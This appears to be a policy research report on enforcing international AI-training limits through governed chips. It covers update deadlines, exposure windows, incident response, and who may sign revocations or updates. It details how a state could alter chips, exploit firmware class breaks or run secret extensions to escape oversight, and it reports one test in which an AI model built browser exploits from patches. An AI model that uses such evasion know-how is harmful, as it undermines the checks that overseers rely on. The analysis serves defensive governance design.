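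The states could also make a deliberate exception for the baseline ruleset that Petrie and colleagues suggest as a fallback. Updates could not reliably repair this ruleset, so a chip that stops completely is safer in this respect. If the states insist on a baseline, it should be as small and slow as they can accept, since State B will have years to study it.

### How quickly owners have updated

No one has imposed an update deadline on a fleet of governed AI chips, so the evidence comes from other machines. Most of those machines' owners wanted to be secure and were just slow to update, whereas State B might delay on purpose. But State B's chips are nearly identical and have one owner, which should make them much easier to update.

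#### Intel's confidential-computing servers

When Intel fixes a flaw that affects SGX or TDX, it publishes signed data that verifiers use to check which versions are current. Machines without the fix then receive a worse rating. Intel calls this process a trusted computing base recovery, and it is the nearest existing equivalent of steps 4 to 7.

For years, the fixes reached owners slowly. Researchers downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six computer and motherboard makers and searched about 173,000 microcode updates for fixes to six SGX flaws. The median time from public disclosure to an available fix ranged from 25 days at HP to 125 days at Lenovo, and was 52 days for the median maker. The real delays were longer, because these figures leave out products that never received a fix and count only the time until a fix was available, not until owners installed it.

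Version-bound keys were partly responsible. On the older SGX systems, the processor derived its keys before the operating system started. Microsoft released fixes for three of the six flaws within a week, but Windows loaded them after the processor had derived its keys, so only a new BIOS could change the version the machine attested to. Intel has since added ways to update many machines while they are running.

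To show what an attacker could do in the meantime, the same researchers bought a server with a processor flaw that Intel had disclosed in August 2022. Intel's service still rated the machine as trusted months later, so the researchers could join a blockchain network called Secret and extract the master secret that protected all its users' private data. Intel had planned to lower the rating by March 2023 and brought the date forward for some platforms after the researchers contacted it.

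Intel has since given owners more time. *Act now* (Beekman, 2025), a post by an employee of the security company Fortanix, says that valid versions of Intel's data used to be at most six weeks apart. The gap grew to six months for the March 2024 recovery and to 12 months for the November 2024 recovery. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists TDX flaws that the company disclosed on 10 February 2026. By default, verifiers will not receive data that requires the fixes until 10 February 2027.

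Intel's reason is that immediate enforcement could deny service to a large share of a customer's users. That makes sense for a company with customers worldwide, but State A should not accept the default. It can request the "early" data on the day of disclosure (Scott_R_Intel, *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*), and Intel's verification service lets customers set a different grace period. State A must also check the number of the data set it receives. Beekman notes that until Intel began publishing these numbers in 2025, a data-centre operator could pass on an old set that was still valid, and a verifier relying only on Intel's root certificate could not detect this.

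Intel stops looking for vulnerabilities in a processor after its end-of-servicing date, and the processor can no longer get a positive rating. For governed chips, somebody would have to keep writing patches for as long as the chips were useful. If the manufacturer stopped after five years, the approvers would have to choose between renewing firmware that nobody maintained and shutting down working chips.

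#### Secure Boot on personal computers

Revoking old software can take years longer than fixing it, as happened with Windows. In January 2022, Microsoft fixed a flaw in the program that starts Windows. But the old program still had a valid signature, and malware called BlackLotus used its own copy to bypass Secure Boot on fully updated machines. Microsoft released a way to block the old programs in May 2023 but left it switched off. It first planned to enforce the block in early 2024, then said enforcement would not begin before January 2026, four years after the original fix.

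Microsoft had good reason to be cautious, because the block is permanent on each computer and stops old recovery discs and backup systems from starting. State B's data centres would have fewer forgotten discs, but they might well have spare servers and test equipment that depended on old firmware.

Three of Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates, issued in 2011, expired in June and October 2026. Microsoft had said beforehand that computers without the replacement certificates would still start normally but would stop receiving some security updates for the start-up process. A certificate's expiry date enforces a deadline only if the device checks the date and stops working once it has passed.

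#### US federal agencies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order US civilian agencies to patch their systems. Its first such directive, in 2015, gave them 30 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems. CISA later reported that the average time to fix such flaws had fallen from 149 days to 20. A November 2021 directive created a catalogue of flaws that attackers were already using and set a standard deadline of two weeks for fixing recent ones.

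Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for vulnerable systems, reported in 2024 that organisations of all kinds had fixed only about 40% of the catalogued flaws by CISA's dates. Federal agencies, for which the dates are binding, met them more often than other organisations. The difference is reasonable evidence that a binding deadline speeds up patching, although agencies may also have had better warning and more help.

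CISA's shortest deadlines show the limits of requiring updates. In September 2025 it gave agencies about a day to patch certain Cisco firewalls that attackers were exploiting. In November it reported that agencies had marked some devices as patched that were still running vulnerable versions. Attestation would catch such honest mistakes immediately. The attackers had also changed the start-up code on some older models without secure boot, so that their access survived software updates.

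### A deadline that a data centre could keep

Installing an update should not take State B long. If each chip were out of use for an hour, updating all 100,000 would take up about 4,200 chip-days, or roughly $85,000 of hardware time at the prices used earlier. Monthly updates would cost only about $1 million a year. A training run across the whole fleet would have to pause, but large runs already save their progress regularly.

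Most of the time is spent finding out whether the patch works. The rollout would take 14 days, with two days for the first 1,000 chips, ten for the rest at about 10,000 a day, and two for stragglers. Federal agencies have averaged 20 days with far more varied equipment, so two weeks from the approvers' last signature seems credible for an emergency, and 30 days seems comfortable for ordinary security updates. A deadline of a few days would be realistic only for patches that chips can load while running, and it would leave little time to notice a faulty patch.

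These deadlines would have to come from weekly licences that name a minimum version. The three-month lifetime in the flexHEG reports is a sensible backstop. One-month lifetimes are also feasible for the first versions, since the approvers could re-sign the same code with a later date when there was nothing to fix. Intel's 12 months would be far too long, because State B could use a publicly known bug to complete several frontier training runs in that time.

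An isolated site that a courier visits once a month could not meet a two-week deadline. The states would have to send couriers weekly, install data diodes or give such sites longer deadlines. If they chose longer deadlines, they should limit how many chips State B could keep at those sites.

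## How much time these responses buy

An update deadline is only the last part of the delay between a compromise and the moment it stops being useful to State B. State A first has to discover the compromise and decide what to do about it, and State B can use the chip in the meantime. The whole delay is the exposure window:

exposure window = time to detect + time to decide + time until the licence or firmware expires

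If State B breaks chips at a steady rate, the multiplication that earlier gave the number of compromised chips State A still trusts also gives the number State B can use at once:

usable compromised chips = chips broken per day × exposure window

The second formula is an instance of Little's law from queueing theory. The inputs below are illustrative because nobody has measured how fast a state could break governed chips or how soon inspectors would notice.

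### Breaking five chips a day

Suppose State B has learned to alter the circuit that records a chip's work, so that the chip can join a forbidden training run and report something harmless. The licence check still works. State B alters five chips a day, State A takes 60 days to discover each one, and the regulator takes another seven to decide to stop licensing it. If the chip received a 90-day licence just before that decision, State B can use it for 157 days in all.

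| Licence length | Time to detect | Exposure window | Chips usable at once | Forbidden work in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 60 days | 157 days | 785 | 511,000 chip-days |
| 7 days | 60 days | 74 days | 370 | 256,000 chip-days |
| 7 days | 30 days | 44 days | 220 | 156,000 chip-days |

These are upper limits. On average, a licence will be half used when the regulator decides, which reduces the first window to 112 days and the number of chips to 560.

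Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 115,000 chip-days, so in two years State B could do that much computing four times in the first case and once in the last. It would still be far from a frontier training run. Petrie designed the embedded off-switch to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. To use that many at once, State B would need to break 64 chips a day in the first case and 227 a day in the last.

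### When to spend on detection instead of licences

A day saved at any stage saves five chips, so it makes sense to shorten the longest stage first. Halving a 90-day licence saves up to 45 days, while halving the detection time saves 30. The two savings are equal when licences last 60 days, and faster detection saves more when licences are shorter than that. If licences are typically half used when the regulator acts, this threshold rises to 120 days.

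Shortening licences to less than a week gains little. Daily licences would save another six days, or 30 chips. State A could save as much by detecting each compromise 10% sooner, without making every server outage so disruptive.

Licence length matters much more if State B breaks the agreement openly. State A then needs no time to detect the breach, and the window is 97 days with 90-day licences but 14 days with weekly ones. This is probably the best reason to have weekly licences.

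Random inspections are a poor way to reach the 60-day figure. A fairly small number can reveal that State B is altering chips, but finding each altered chip within 60 days on average would take about 1,670 a day. State A would need automatic signals, such as missed "all OK" messages, or a way to act on the first discovery. For example, if inspectors found one altered chip in a building of 10,000, the regulator could stop renewing licences for the whole building until they had cleared it. At 500 chips a day, that would take 20 days and waste at most $4 million of hardware time at the earlier prices.

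### One flaw in all 100,000 chips

Now suppose a researcher reports a firmware flaw that lets State B run forbidden work on its entire fleet. The patch takes 45 days, and the update deadline falls 90 days after that. State B could get up to 13.5 million chip-days of forbidden work. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100 at 16-bit precision, and training uses 40% of that speed, the total is:

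100,000 chips × 135 days × 86,400 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 4.7 × 10^26 operations

That is enough to train a frontier model. The largest training run listed by Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. According to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26, including post-training. A reply to the post says the Mythos and Fable models may have used more. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* estimates about 10^27 for Mythos, assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which is roughly twice as fast as 16-bit on an H100. With 8-bit arithmetic, State B's total would also be close to 10^27.

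A single 135-day run would be long compared with DeepSeek-V3's 56 days. But longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, and State B could also carry out several shorter runs. State B's whole fleet would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days, while the 785 chips in the earlier case would need about ten years.

People disagree about how much such a run would matter. Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement only needs to govern the moving frontier, because whoever has the most computing power can build defences against weaker models. The largest data centre Epoch AI knows of has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and could do State B's 135 days of work in 19 days. backslashN worries that if strong models need so little computing power, small unmonitored clusters will soon be dangerous, or already are. If the danger lies in a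 fixed capability, such as help with making a weapon, a larger data centre elsewhere offers little protection.

#### Shortening the window

A 14-day deadline after the same 45-day wait for a patch would cut the total to 2.0 × 10^26 operations. If the flaw leaves the licence check intact, the regulator could reduce the total further by refusing renewals before a patch exists. With a week to decide and weekly licences, State B would get 14 days of computing, or 4.8 × 10^25 operations. The fleet would then stand idle for a month waiting for the patch, at a cost of about $62 million. That seems a reasonable price to prevent a forbidden frontier run, although State B would bear the cost of a flaw it did not create.

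State B may learn of the flaw only from the patch, and AI models can now turn patches into attacks cheaply. Writing in *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. A flaw in a guarantee processor might be harder to exploit, but State B could spend far more than $1,000. It would be unwise to assume that a 90-day deadline gives State B less than 90 days of use.

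State B may also have found the flaw before the researcher did. Each day of secret use by the whole fleet adds 3.5 × 10^24 operations, so a 60-day head start would add another 2.1 × 10^26.

### Without a working licence check

Suppose that State B's five altered chips a day also bypass the licence check. State A still discovers each one after 60 days and the regulator still refuses to license it, but the chip keeps running, so the exposure window has no end. State B has 1,825 such chips after one year and 3,650 after two. By then they could have done 1.3 million chip-days of work, which is 2.6 times the total with a working check and 90-day licences, and more than eight times the total in the best case.

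Even so, two years of this work comes to about 4.6 × 10^25 operations, a tenth of what the firmware flaw could give State B in 135 days. A class break is therefore a much greater threat to a limit on frontier training. If a class break also defeated the licence check, State B could do about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year for as long as the chips lasted.

State A would have three responses left:

- It can keep the altered chips out of clusters of honest ones, although State B can still link them to each other.
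- Somebody can seize the chips. That is realistic if they belong to a company and its government cooperates, but not if they belong to State B.
- State A and its allies can put pressure on State B, for instance by refusing to sell it new chips.

The last response, cutting off a state's supply of new chips, could hurt that state considerably within a few years. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, so a state without new chips would soon fall behind. Cutting off supply would work less well against a state that makes its own chips.

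### How far to trust these numbers

The calculation assumes that State B breaks chips at a constant rate, but it would probably get faster with practice. At 50 chips a day, the 370 usable chips in the second case would become 3,700. State B could also perfect its method on a few chips and wait before using it widely. If it could then alter 200 a day, it might have 14,800 in use after 74 days, before State A had stopped any of them.

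Breaks may not be independent either, because someone who corrupts a production run could compromise 1,000 chips at once. Aarne and Petrie propose extensively testing one in every thousand finished devices. This would give a 63% chance of examining at least one of those 1,000 chips, though testers might miss the flaw. They also propose distributing chips to buyers at random. If State B bought 100,000 of a million chips, it would receive only about 100 of the corrupted ones.

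The average detection time is the least reliable input, because a few chips that go unnoticed for a long time can dominate it. Suppose State A finds 90% of altered chips after 30 days and the other 10% after two years. The average is 100 days. With weekly licences, State B would have about 570 compromised chips in use, and roughly 370 of them would be chips that take two years to find. Detection would look fast in State A's records, because most of the cases it had solved would have taken 30 days.

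Ordinary failures would also help hide missing chips. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's report of 466 interruptions in 54 days while it trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. At the same rate, State B's fleet would have about 54 interruptions a day, so five more chips away for "repair" would not stand out.

### How long a window an agreement could survive

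Aarne and Petrie model two rival powers that must each decide whether to cheat. They give keeping the agreement a value of 1. Let *V* be the value of winning an AI race, *d* the probability that a race ends in disaster for both, and *w* the probability that the first to cheat wins if there is no disaster. Losing and disaster both count as zero. Cheating does not pay if:

*V* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1

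With *V* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, the agreement is stable as long as *w* is below 74%. If State A detects cheating quickly, both sides start the race from similar positions and *w* stays near 50%. A longer exposure window gives the cheater a bigger lead and raises *w*.

This explains why the window can matter even if State A cannot undo the violation, but it does not show whether 44 or 157 days is short enough, because nobody has a good way to convert days into a probability of winning. The limit on *w* also depends heavily on *V*, and would fall to 56% if State B valued winning twice as much as the agreement. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes cheating somewhat more tempting than the model implies.

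They also point out that when chips enforce an agreement, a state that gets around the hardware gains a larger advantage, because its rival's chips still obey the rules. A class break therefore threatens the agreement as well as the limit on training.

### What to do after each kind of failure

NIST's 2012 guide to handling computer-security incidents, revised in 2025, starts with preparation, followed by detection, containment, repair and a review of what went wrong. The same order suits governed chips. The table begins at containment and uses the five kinds of failure from the earlier comparison.

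| Failure | On the first day | In the next two weeks | Before trust returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device key extracted | Suspend the key; save the signed evidence | Inspect the chip and others from the same building and delivery; re-form its clusters with new session keys | Replace the chip, unless new firmware gives it a key that State B cannot derive |
| Enforcement logic bypassed on one chip | Suspend its key; refuse new licences; demand to see the chip | Take it to the joint facility; inspect its neighbours; if State B refuses, apply the agreed penalties | Find out how State B altered it, check for others, then destroy it |
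| Class break in firmware | Start on a patch; decide whether to refuse renewals; send more inspectors | Sign the patch if it is ready; test it on 1,000 chips; set a 14-day deadline | Force a restart; require a signature from the new version's key; investigate earlier work |
| Class break in silicon | Stop relying on attestations; refuse renewals if the licence check still works; watch power and network use | Look for a firmware workaround; permit only work that outside monitors can check | Replace the chips, starting with the largest clusters |
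| Auditor's, regulator's or approver's key stolen | Suspend the key; sign with a spare | Publish the revocation; deliver the new list of signers to the chips; re-examine old signatures | Find out how the thief got in; generate a new key on clean equipment |

State A may be tempted to delay containment, because suspending one altered chip would show State B that its method can be detected, and State B may then hide the rest. NIST's guide notes that defenders sometimes gather evidence by letting an attacker continue, but warns that the attacker may do more damage in the meantime. If State B breaks chips individually at five a day, waiting a week for a surprise inspection allows only 35 more breaks and could reveal hundreds of altered chips. After a class break, a week's delay could let State B perform 2.4 × 10^25 operations, so the regulator should act at once.

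### What to prepare

NIST's key-management guidance recommends a written recovery plan for compromised keys. The plan should list every key, name the people to notify and the people who will act, and explain how to issue replacements. For governed chips, the list should also record which chips store the public half of each key and whether anyone can change it. The joint office should install the spare keys' public halves in the chips before any key is compromised.

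Rehearsals would replace some of the guesses in this calculation with measurements. Twice a year, without warning its staff, the regulator could withdraw permission from a few hundred test chips and time how long the last one took to stop. The approvers could sign and install a harmless emergency patch. Both states could let a specialist team alter 20 chips and see how soon the inspectors found them. Aarne and Petrie propose something similar for chip factories, where teams that include intelligence agencies would try to compromise production and earn a reward if they succeeded.

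Reserve chips make it easier to suspend suspicious chips in use, because an honest owner can keep working on the replacements. A reserve of 1,000 chips would cost about $30 million and cover 1% of State B's fleet. The states should keep the reserve in a sealed joint store and update its firmware whenever they update the other chips.

No affordable reserve could replace the whole fleet after a class break in silicon. State B could instead split its fleet between two independent chip designs, so that one flaw would normally affect only 50,000 chips. This would halve both the potential forbidden work and the number of honest chips that had to stop. It would also give attackers two designs to search for flaws, but the split seems worthwhile because the worst case is so much worse than the others.

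After a compromise, inspection rights are the hardest thing to obtain, because State B then has the most to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that inspectors could start counting chips by their unique identifiers within a year, and that joint monitoring of data centres' perimeters and entrances would take less than two. The paper cites the inspection rules of START, the nuclear arms reduction treaty, as a precedent. Baker and colleagues would also have inspectors check a data centre's design, as nuclear inspectors do, to make sure it has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds limited interviews with staff as spot checks.

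The agreement should specify in advance how inspection rights expand after a discovery. One altered chip might entitle State A to inspect the whole building within two days. A second in another building might entitle it to inspect every site and to double the number of routine inspections for a year. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught cheating could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to rebuild trust. State B is more likely to agree to such terms before anyone knows which side will need them.

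## Who may revoke, disable or update, and how that power can fail

The agreement must name the parties whose signatures can revoke, disable or update State B's chips. Those signers could repair the chips in an emergency, but they could also shut them down over an unrelated trade dispute or delay a repair that everyone else wants.

### Four ways to assign the power

| Who decides | Speed in an emergency | Main danger | Who can block a repair |
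|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Fast | Its home government orders it to disable a rival's chips | The vendor |
| One government | Fast | It uses the chips as leverage in other disputes | That government |
| All approvers together | Slow | One approver holds out for concessions | Any approver |
| A supermajority | In between | The majority writes rules that hurt one state | A large enough minority |

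Vendors currently hold this power. Nvidia signs the firmware for its GPUs and decides which of the GPUs' keys to revoke, so it can act without negotiating with anyone. But State B would expect the vendor's home government to pressure the vendor, which also has commercial reasons not to disable a customer's chips.

A single government could hold the power to revoke, disable or update chips within its own borders. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that need a licence from the government of the country where they are meant to operate. This would help a government control its own companies, but it would not restrain the government itself, which could license its own chips.

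For rules that bind several states, Aarne and Petrie's basic design requires every approver to sign. This makes it hard for one group to use the rules for its own political ends. It also means the approver most willing to take risks determines how strict the rules can be, and adding approvers makes it more likely that one of them will be very willing to take risks. Smaller states could share one seat, which would give them a reason to join.

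Under a supermajority rule, states could have different numbers of votes, and even a large multinational company might negotiate for some. If an update needed 75 of 100 votes, a state with 26 could block it alone. A state with fewer votes would have to worry that the others might slow down a type of chip it mainly uses, or force it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on enough votes for a veto, which brings back the main problem with unanimity. States might accept fewer votes if they were very unsure who would end up in the minority.

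Licences need a different signing threshold from updates, because refusing to sign a licence stops a chip, whereas refusing to sign an update leaves the chip unchanged until its firmware expires. If the five approvers replaced the regulator as signers of licences and all five had to sign, any one of them could shut down State B's fleet. Petrie and colleagues mention accepting a licence from any one government, but State B would then sign its own. A reasonable compromise is to require signatures from two of the other four approvers. Stopping State B's chips would then take three refusals, and running them without permission would take two stolen keys.

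Location checks can also be used to disable chips. If a chip must get an answer from a trusted nearby server before it runs, the server's operator can stop it from running by not answering. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips send their signals anonymously, so that the operator cannot single one out, and that they trust servers in several states. The operator could still refuse to answer any chip that did not identify itself.

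### When the cheater holds a veto

The hardest case in the flexHEG reports is an approver that has escaped the rules on its own chips and then refuses to sign anything for the other parties' chips. Suppose the agreement limits training on 100,000 chips in State A and on State B's chips, all five approvers must sign every update, and version 10 of the firmware expires on 30 June.

1. In April, State B finds a firmware flaw and uses it to free its whole fleet from the training limit and the expiry date.
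2. In June, the other four approvers propose version 11. State B objects to one of its terms and refuses to sign.
3. On 1 July, State A's chips stop because their firmware has expired. State B's chips keep running.
4. State B offers its signature in return for concessions.

In the next 90 days, State B's fleet could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations, at the speed assumed earlier, while State A's performed none. State A could not patch the flaw, lift the limit on its own chips or remove State B from the list of approvers, because each of these updates needs State B's signature. State A could use the same flaw to free its chips, but only if it knew what the flaw was. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of such a disadvantage could make enforced rules unacceptable to many key states. They also warn that other states might take drastic action to stop one state from gaining so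 much power.

A 4-of-5 rule would let the other approvers sign version 11 without State B. State A's chips could then run again, and the update could lift their training limit. State B's altered chips would ignore the update, so it would not restrain them. State B objects that the same four approvers could outvote it in ordinary times.

A narrower power might be easier to accept. The factory could build a "release" mode into the chips that lifts the training limit on every governed chip in every state. Four approvers could switch this mode on but not rewrite it, so four states could end the enforced limits but could not impose new ones on the fifth. However, any four could abandon the limits at short notice, which weakens one of the main attractions of enforced rules. That still seems better than leaving honest states bound by limits that a cheater has escaped.

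States could also avoid a shared rule-making body. Petrie and colleagues describe "binding commitments", in which each state locks its own chips into a set of rules for a fixed time and cannot undo the lock early. Suppose the commitments lasted 90 days and each state renewed them 30 days before they ran out. A state would stay bound for at most 120 days after its latest renewal, and could then leave without anyone's signature. If it stopped renewing, the others would have 30 days' warning. No state wants to commit first, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that states take turns, locking part of their fleets each time.

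### Extending the life of old firmware

Aarne and Petrie propose letting some fraction of the approvers extend use of the current firmware when talks fail. If three of the five signed an extension in June, State A's chips would keep running in July, and State B could not threaten State A with a shutdown. But those chips would still obey the training limit and still contain the flaw, so State B would keep its advantage.

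The right fraction of approvers to require for an extension depends on which abuse the states fear more. If one signature were enough, no state could pressure the others by refusing to sign. But State B could sign version 11 with everyone else and then secretly sign an extension of version 10 for a hidden data centre, whose chips could not detect that version 11 existed. If an extension took three signatures, State B would need two accomplices, and three refusals would block an extension. The choice is harder with only three approvers, because a majority is then two and any two could pressure the third. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome such leverage, for instance to obtain a fairer distribution of AI's benefits or stricter safety rules.

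Attestation and rollback protection help only partly against secret extensions, because State B could claim some chips were lost in transit and then run the extended firmware on them.

Another proposal is to make double signing technically impossible. Each approver would keep its private key inside a guarantee processor, which would number or date everything it signed and could not sign two versions for the same period. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. State B might still get around this safeguard, because it holds its own signing device and, in this scenario, has already defeated the same kind of hardware.

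The number of signatures required offers better protection than the signing device. If version 11 carries all five signatures and an extension needs three, a secret extension requires three approvers to sign both version 11 and the extension. Even if State B breaks into its own signing device, it cannot make two other governments break into theirs.

Even honest approvers can create a loophole by signing an extension too early. Suppose three of them sign a three-month extension on 1 June as a precaution, and on 10 June all five agree on version 11. State B can keep the extension file and run version 10 until the end of September. Extensions should therefore last only a week or two, and the approvers should sign them only in the last days before the firmware expires.

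### A baseline that never expires

The baseline ruleset described earlier would also make a veto less damaging, because State A's chips could fall back on it in July instead of stopping. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights, because no later update could take it away. It might make extensions unnecessary and would make majority voting easier to accept, since a state that lost a vote could keep the baseline. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept exclusion from frontier research indefinitely.

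A baseline that allowed any work in clusters of up to 16 chips, with only a narrow connection to the outside, would severely restrict training but hardly restrict the use of finished models. State B could divide its fleet into 6,250 such clusters and run a copy of DeepSeek-V3 on each, but training DeepSeek-V3 on one of them would take almost 20 years.

A mistake in the baseline could be permanent, because chips are allowed to run on it forever without updating. For example, if the chips measured their outside connections incorrectly, State B might link thousands of small clusters into a large one and never install the fix.

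Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto as desirable. If AI research and finished models ran on separate chips, the veto could apply only to the research chips, while the chips for finished models ran on the baseline. Frontier development would then continue only if every approver consented, which some people would think right for a technology that could affect everyone.

A "ratchet" would abolish forced updates. The first firmware would be strict, and owners would install a later version only if it allowed them to do more. Nobody could then threaten a shutdown or impose harsher rules. But an owner could also leave any security flaw in the first version unpatched for as long as its chips lasted, so a ratchet seems a poor way to govern an owner that wants to break the rules.

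### When cheating pays

These remedies matter because they change what a state can gain by cheating. In Aarne and Petrie's own notation, the stability condition from the discussion of exposure windows is

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

U(W) is the earlier *V*, the value of winning the race on a scale where keeping the agreement is worth 1. P(doom) is *d*, the probability that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and P(W|D) is *w*, the probability that the first to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. The left side is the expected value of cheating.

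Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1 in their example. A state that valued territory and resources in strict proportion to their amount would have a U(W) between 2 and 10, while a state content with its present position would have one near 1. For P(doom), they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise this figure because a race without coordination would be more dangerous and because lesser catastrophes also count.

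These values give the earlier limit of 74% on P(W|D), since 1 / (1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.74. With a P(doom) of 0.05, the limit is 70%.

If P(doom) is high enough, cheating never pays in this model, even for a state that is certain to win the race. Setting P(W|D) to 1 gives the threshold:

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)

Aarne and Petrie's report wrongly prints the threshold as 1/U(W). When U(W) is 1.5, the correct threshold is 0.33 and the printed one is 0.67, which only makes the agreement look less secure than it is. When U(W) is 3, the error is dangerous, because the correct threshold is 0.67 and the printed one is 0.33. A state that saw a 40% risk of catastrophe and a 90% chance of winning would value cheating at 3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.62, well above the value of complying.

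The same formula shows whether a state already ahead would join. If that state had an 80% chance of winning and the other values stayed at 1.5 and 0.1, racing would be worth 1.08 to it. The state that was behind would have to offer concessions that made the agreement at least 8% more valuable to the leader.

In the model, losing to a rival has a value of zero, the same as catastrophe. If a state valued losing at 0.3 instead, the limit on P(W|D) would fall from 74% to about 68%. The model also treats cheating as all or nothing, whereas a real state might refuse one inspection or do a little private research on breaking its chips. The formula is better for seeing the direction of each factor's effect than for predicting what a government would do.

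### Verification or enforced rules

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verifies compliance would probably be more stable than one whose chips enforce the rules. With verification alone, State A's chips have no built-in restrictions, so it can stop observing the agreement's limits the same day it catches State B cheating. This keeps State B's head start short and P(W|D) near 50%. If the chips enforce the rules, State A must first remove the restrictions on its own chips, while State B may have spent years secretly learning how to remove them from its own.

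Suppose, for illustration, that cheating gives State B a 55% chance of winning under verification and an 85% chance after it breaks an enforced system. If U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1, cheating is worth 0.74 under verification and 1.15 under enforcement. State B would comply with the verified agreement and break the enforced one as soon as it could.

Verification also gives governments less new power to abuse. It cannot stop anyone's chips, and owners always know what they are proving and can refuse an illegal demand.

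The case for enforced rules is that State B can escape them only if it finds a flaw, whereas it can abandon a verified agreement at any time. If nobody finds a flaw, the rules hold even against a government that has changed its mind. They also apply to those who do not fear punishment, such as terrorists, and to states strong enough to resist it.

A verified agreement could also collapse very suddenly, because every state would still have all its unrestricted chips and could switch them all to forbidden work at once. Aarne and Petrie point out that this danger might itself discourage cheating, because a higher P(doom) makes the agreement more stable in their model. But the danger would remain if the agreement collapsed anyway.

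Another argument for enforcement is that State A would detect a violation too late to respond if a few hours of forbidden computing could do catastrophic damage or give one side a decisive advantage. Aarne and Petrie did not find this scenario particularly plausible in April 2025, but their judgement needs regular review because it depends on what AI systems can accomplish in a short time.

A mixed arrangement looks most workable. State B's government could require licences from its own companies, and State A could verify the results. Enforcement would restrain smugglers and firms without giving State A an off-switch for State B's data centres. It would not restrain a government that openly broke the agreement. A state that considered such a breach intolerable would still want shared enforcement, preferably with the release mode described above.

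### The dispute over kill switches

Most public argument about remote disablement has concerned a single vendor or a single government. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 chips in July 2025, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions on exported chips. Nvidia published a statement against kill switches on 5 August, comparing one to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Five days later, a social-media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster still called the H20 unsafe and claimed that a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown. A vendor's denial could hardly settle the matter because outsiders could not inspect the whole design.

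Sabotage and coercion are the most serious objections. Someone who stole the right keys might stop a country's AI services during a crisis, and a regulator might threaten to do so to win a trade dispute. Requiring several signatures on firmware is a good defence against sabotage by update, but requiring several for a licence can make the problem worse. If a licence needed signatures from five independent servers and each was down 1% of the time, at least one signature would be unavailable 4.9% of the time. If it needed signatures from any two of four such servers, too few would be available only about 0.0004% of the time.

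A public log would make coercion harder to hide. The regulator would have to sign and publish each refusal with its reason. A request unanswered for 24 hours should count as a refusal that State B could challenge, because silence leaves no record. The log could also help an honest owner. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state whose chips had gone missing could regain trust by proving that nobody had issued licences for them. State A would then know that the missing chips were idle, provided their licence checks still worked.

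Mistaken revocations should be open to appeal. A panel with members from both states and a neutral country could order the regulator to issue a new licence, ideally before the previous week-long one expires. In doubtful cases involving a few chips, State B might receive short temporary licences while the panel decides. Wrongly idling 1,000 chips for ten days would waste about $200,000 in hardware at the prices given earlier, which a compensation fund could easily pay. An appeal should not delay the response to a class break.

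Graded throttling would limit the harm from mistakes and give both sides time to negotiate. The regulator might start by confining the chips to small clusters, which would stop large training runs but leave most services working. It could then slow the chips down, and stop them completely only as a last step. A cheater would also benefit from the delay, so the agreement should let the regulator skip steps when the evidence is strong.

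These safeguards make the system less valuable to an attacker, but intelligence agencies would still target the keys, the licence servers and the log. A flaw in the licence check could also lock honest owners out of their chips or let dishonest owners escape the restrictions. Nvidia is right that a chip without an off-switch does not have this problem. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how dangerous unrestricted AI development would be.

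Of the objections to an off-switch, lost sales is the hardest to answer. Logs and appeals would not persuade a buyer who could get a similar chip without one. Buyers would lose that choice if the governments of all the leading manufacturers agreed to require off-switches, but no such agreement exists. Governments could instead reward buyers for accepting an off-switch by allowing chips that have one to be sold in places that could not otherwise get them. American legislators have proposed a similar incentive for chips with location checks.

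### US law in December 2026

The Chip Security Act has advanced quickly this year but is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 on 26 March, according to American Compass. In July senators prepared to add it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's reaction to that plan. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed the measures in early December, according to Politico, as cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

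Renewed criticism of Nvidia's compliance with export controls then sped up the legislation, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The negotiated defence bill was released on 8 December and includes all three measures, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of other outlets' reports. The bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December, and both chambers still had to hold final votes.

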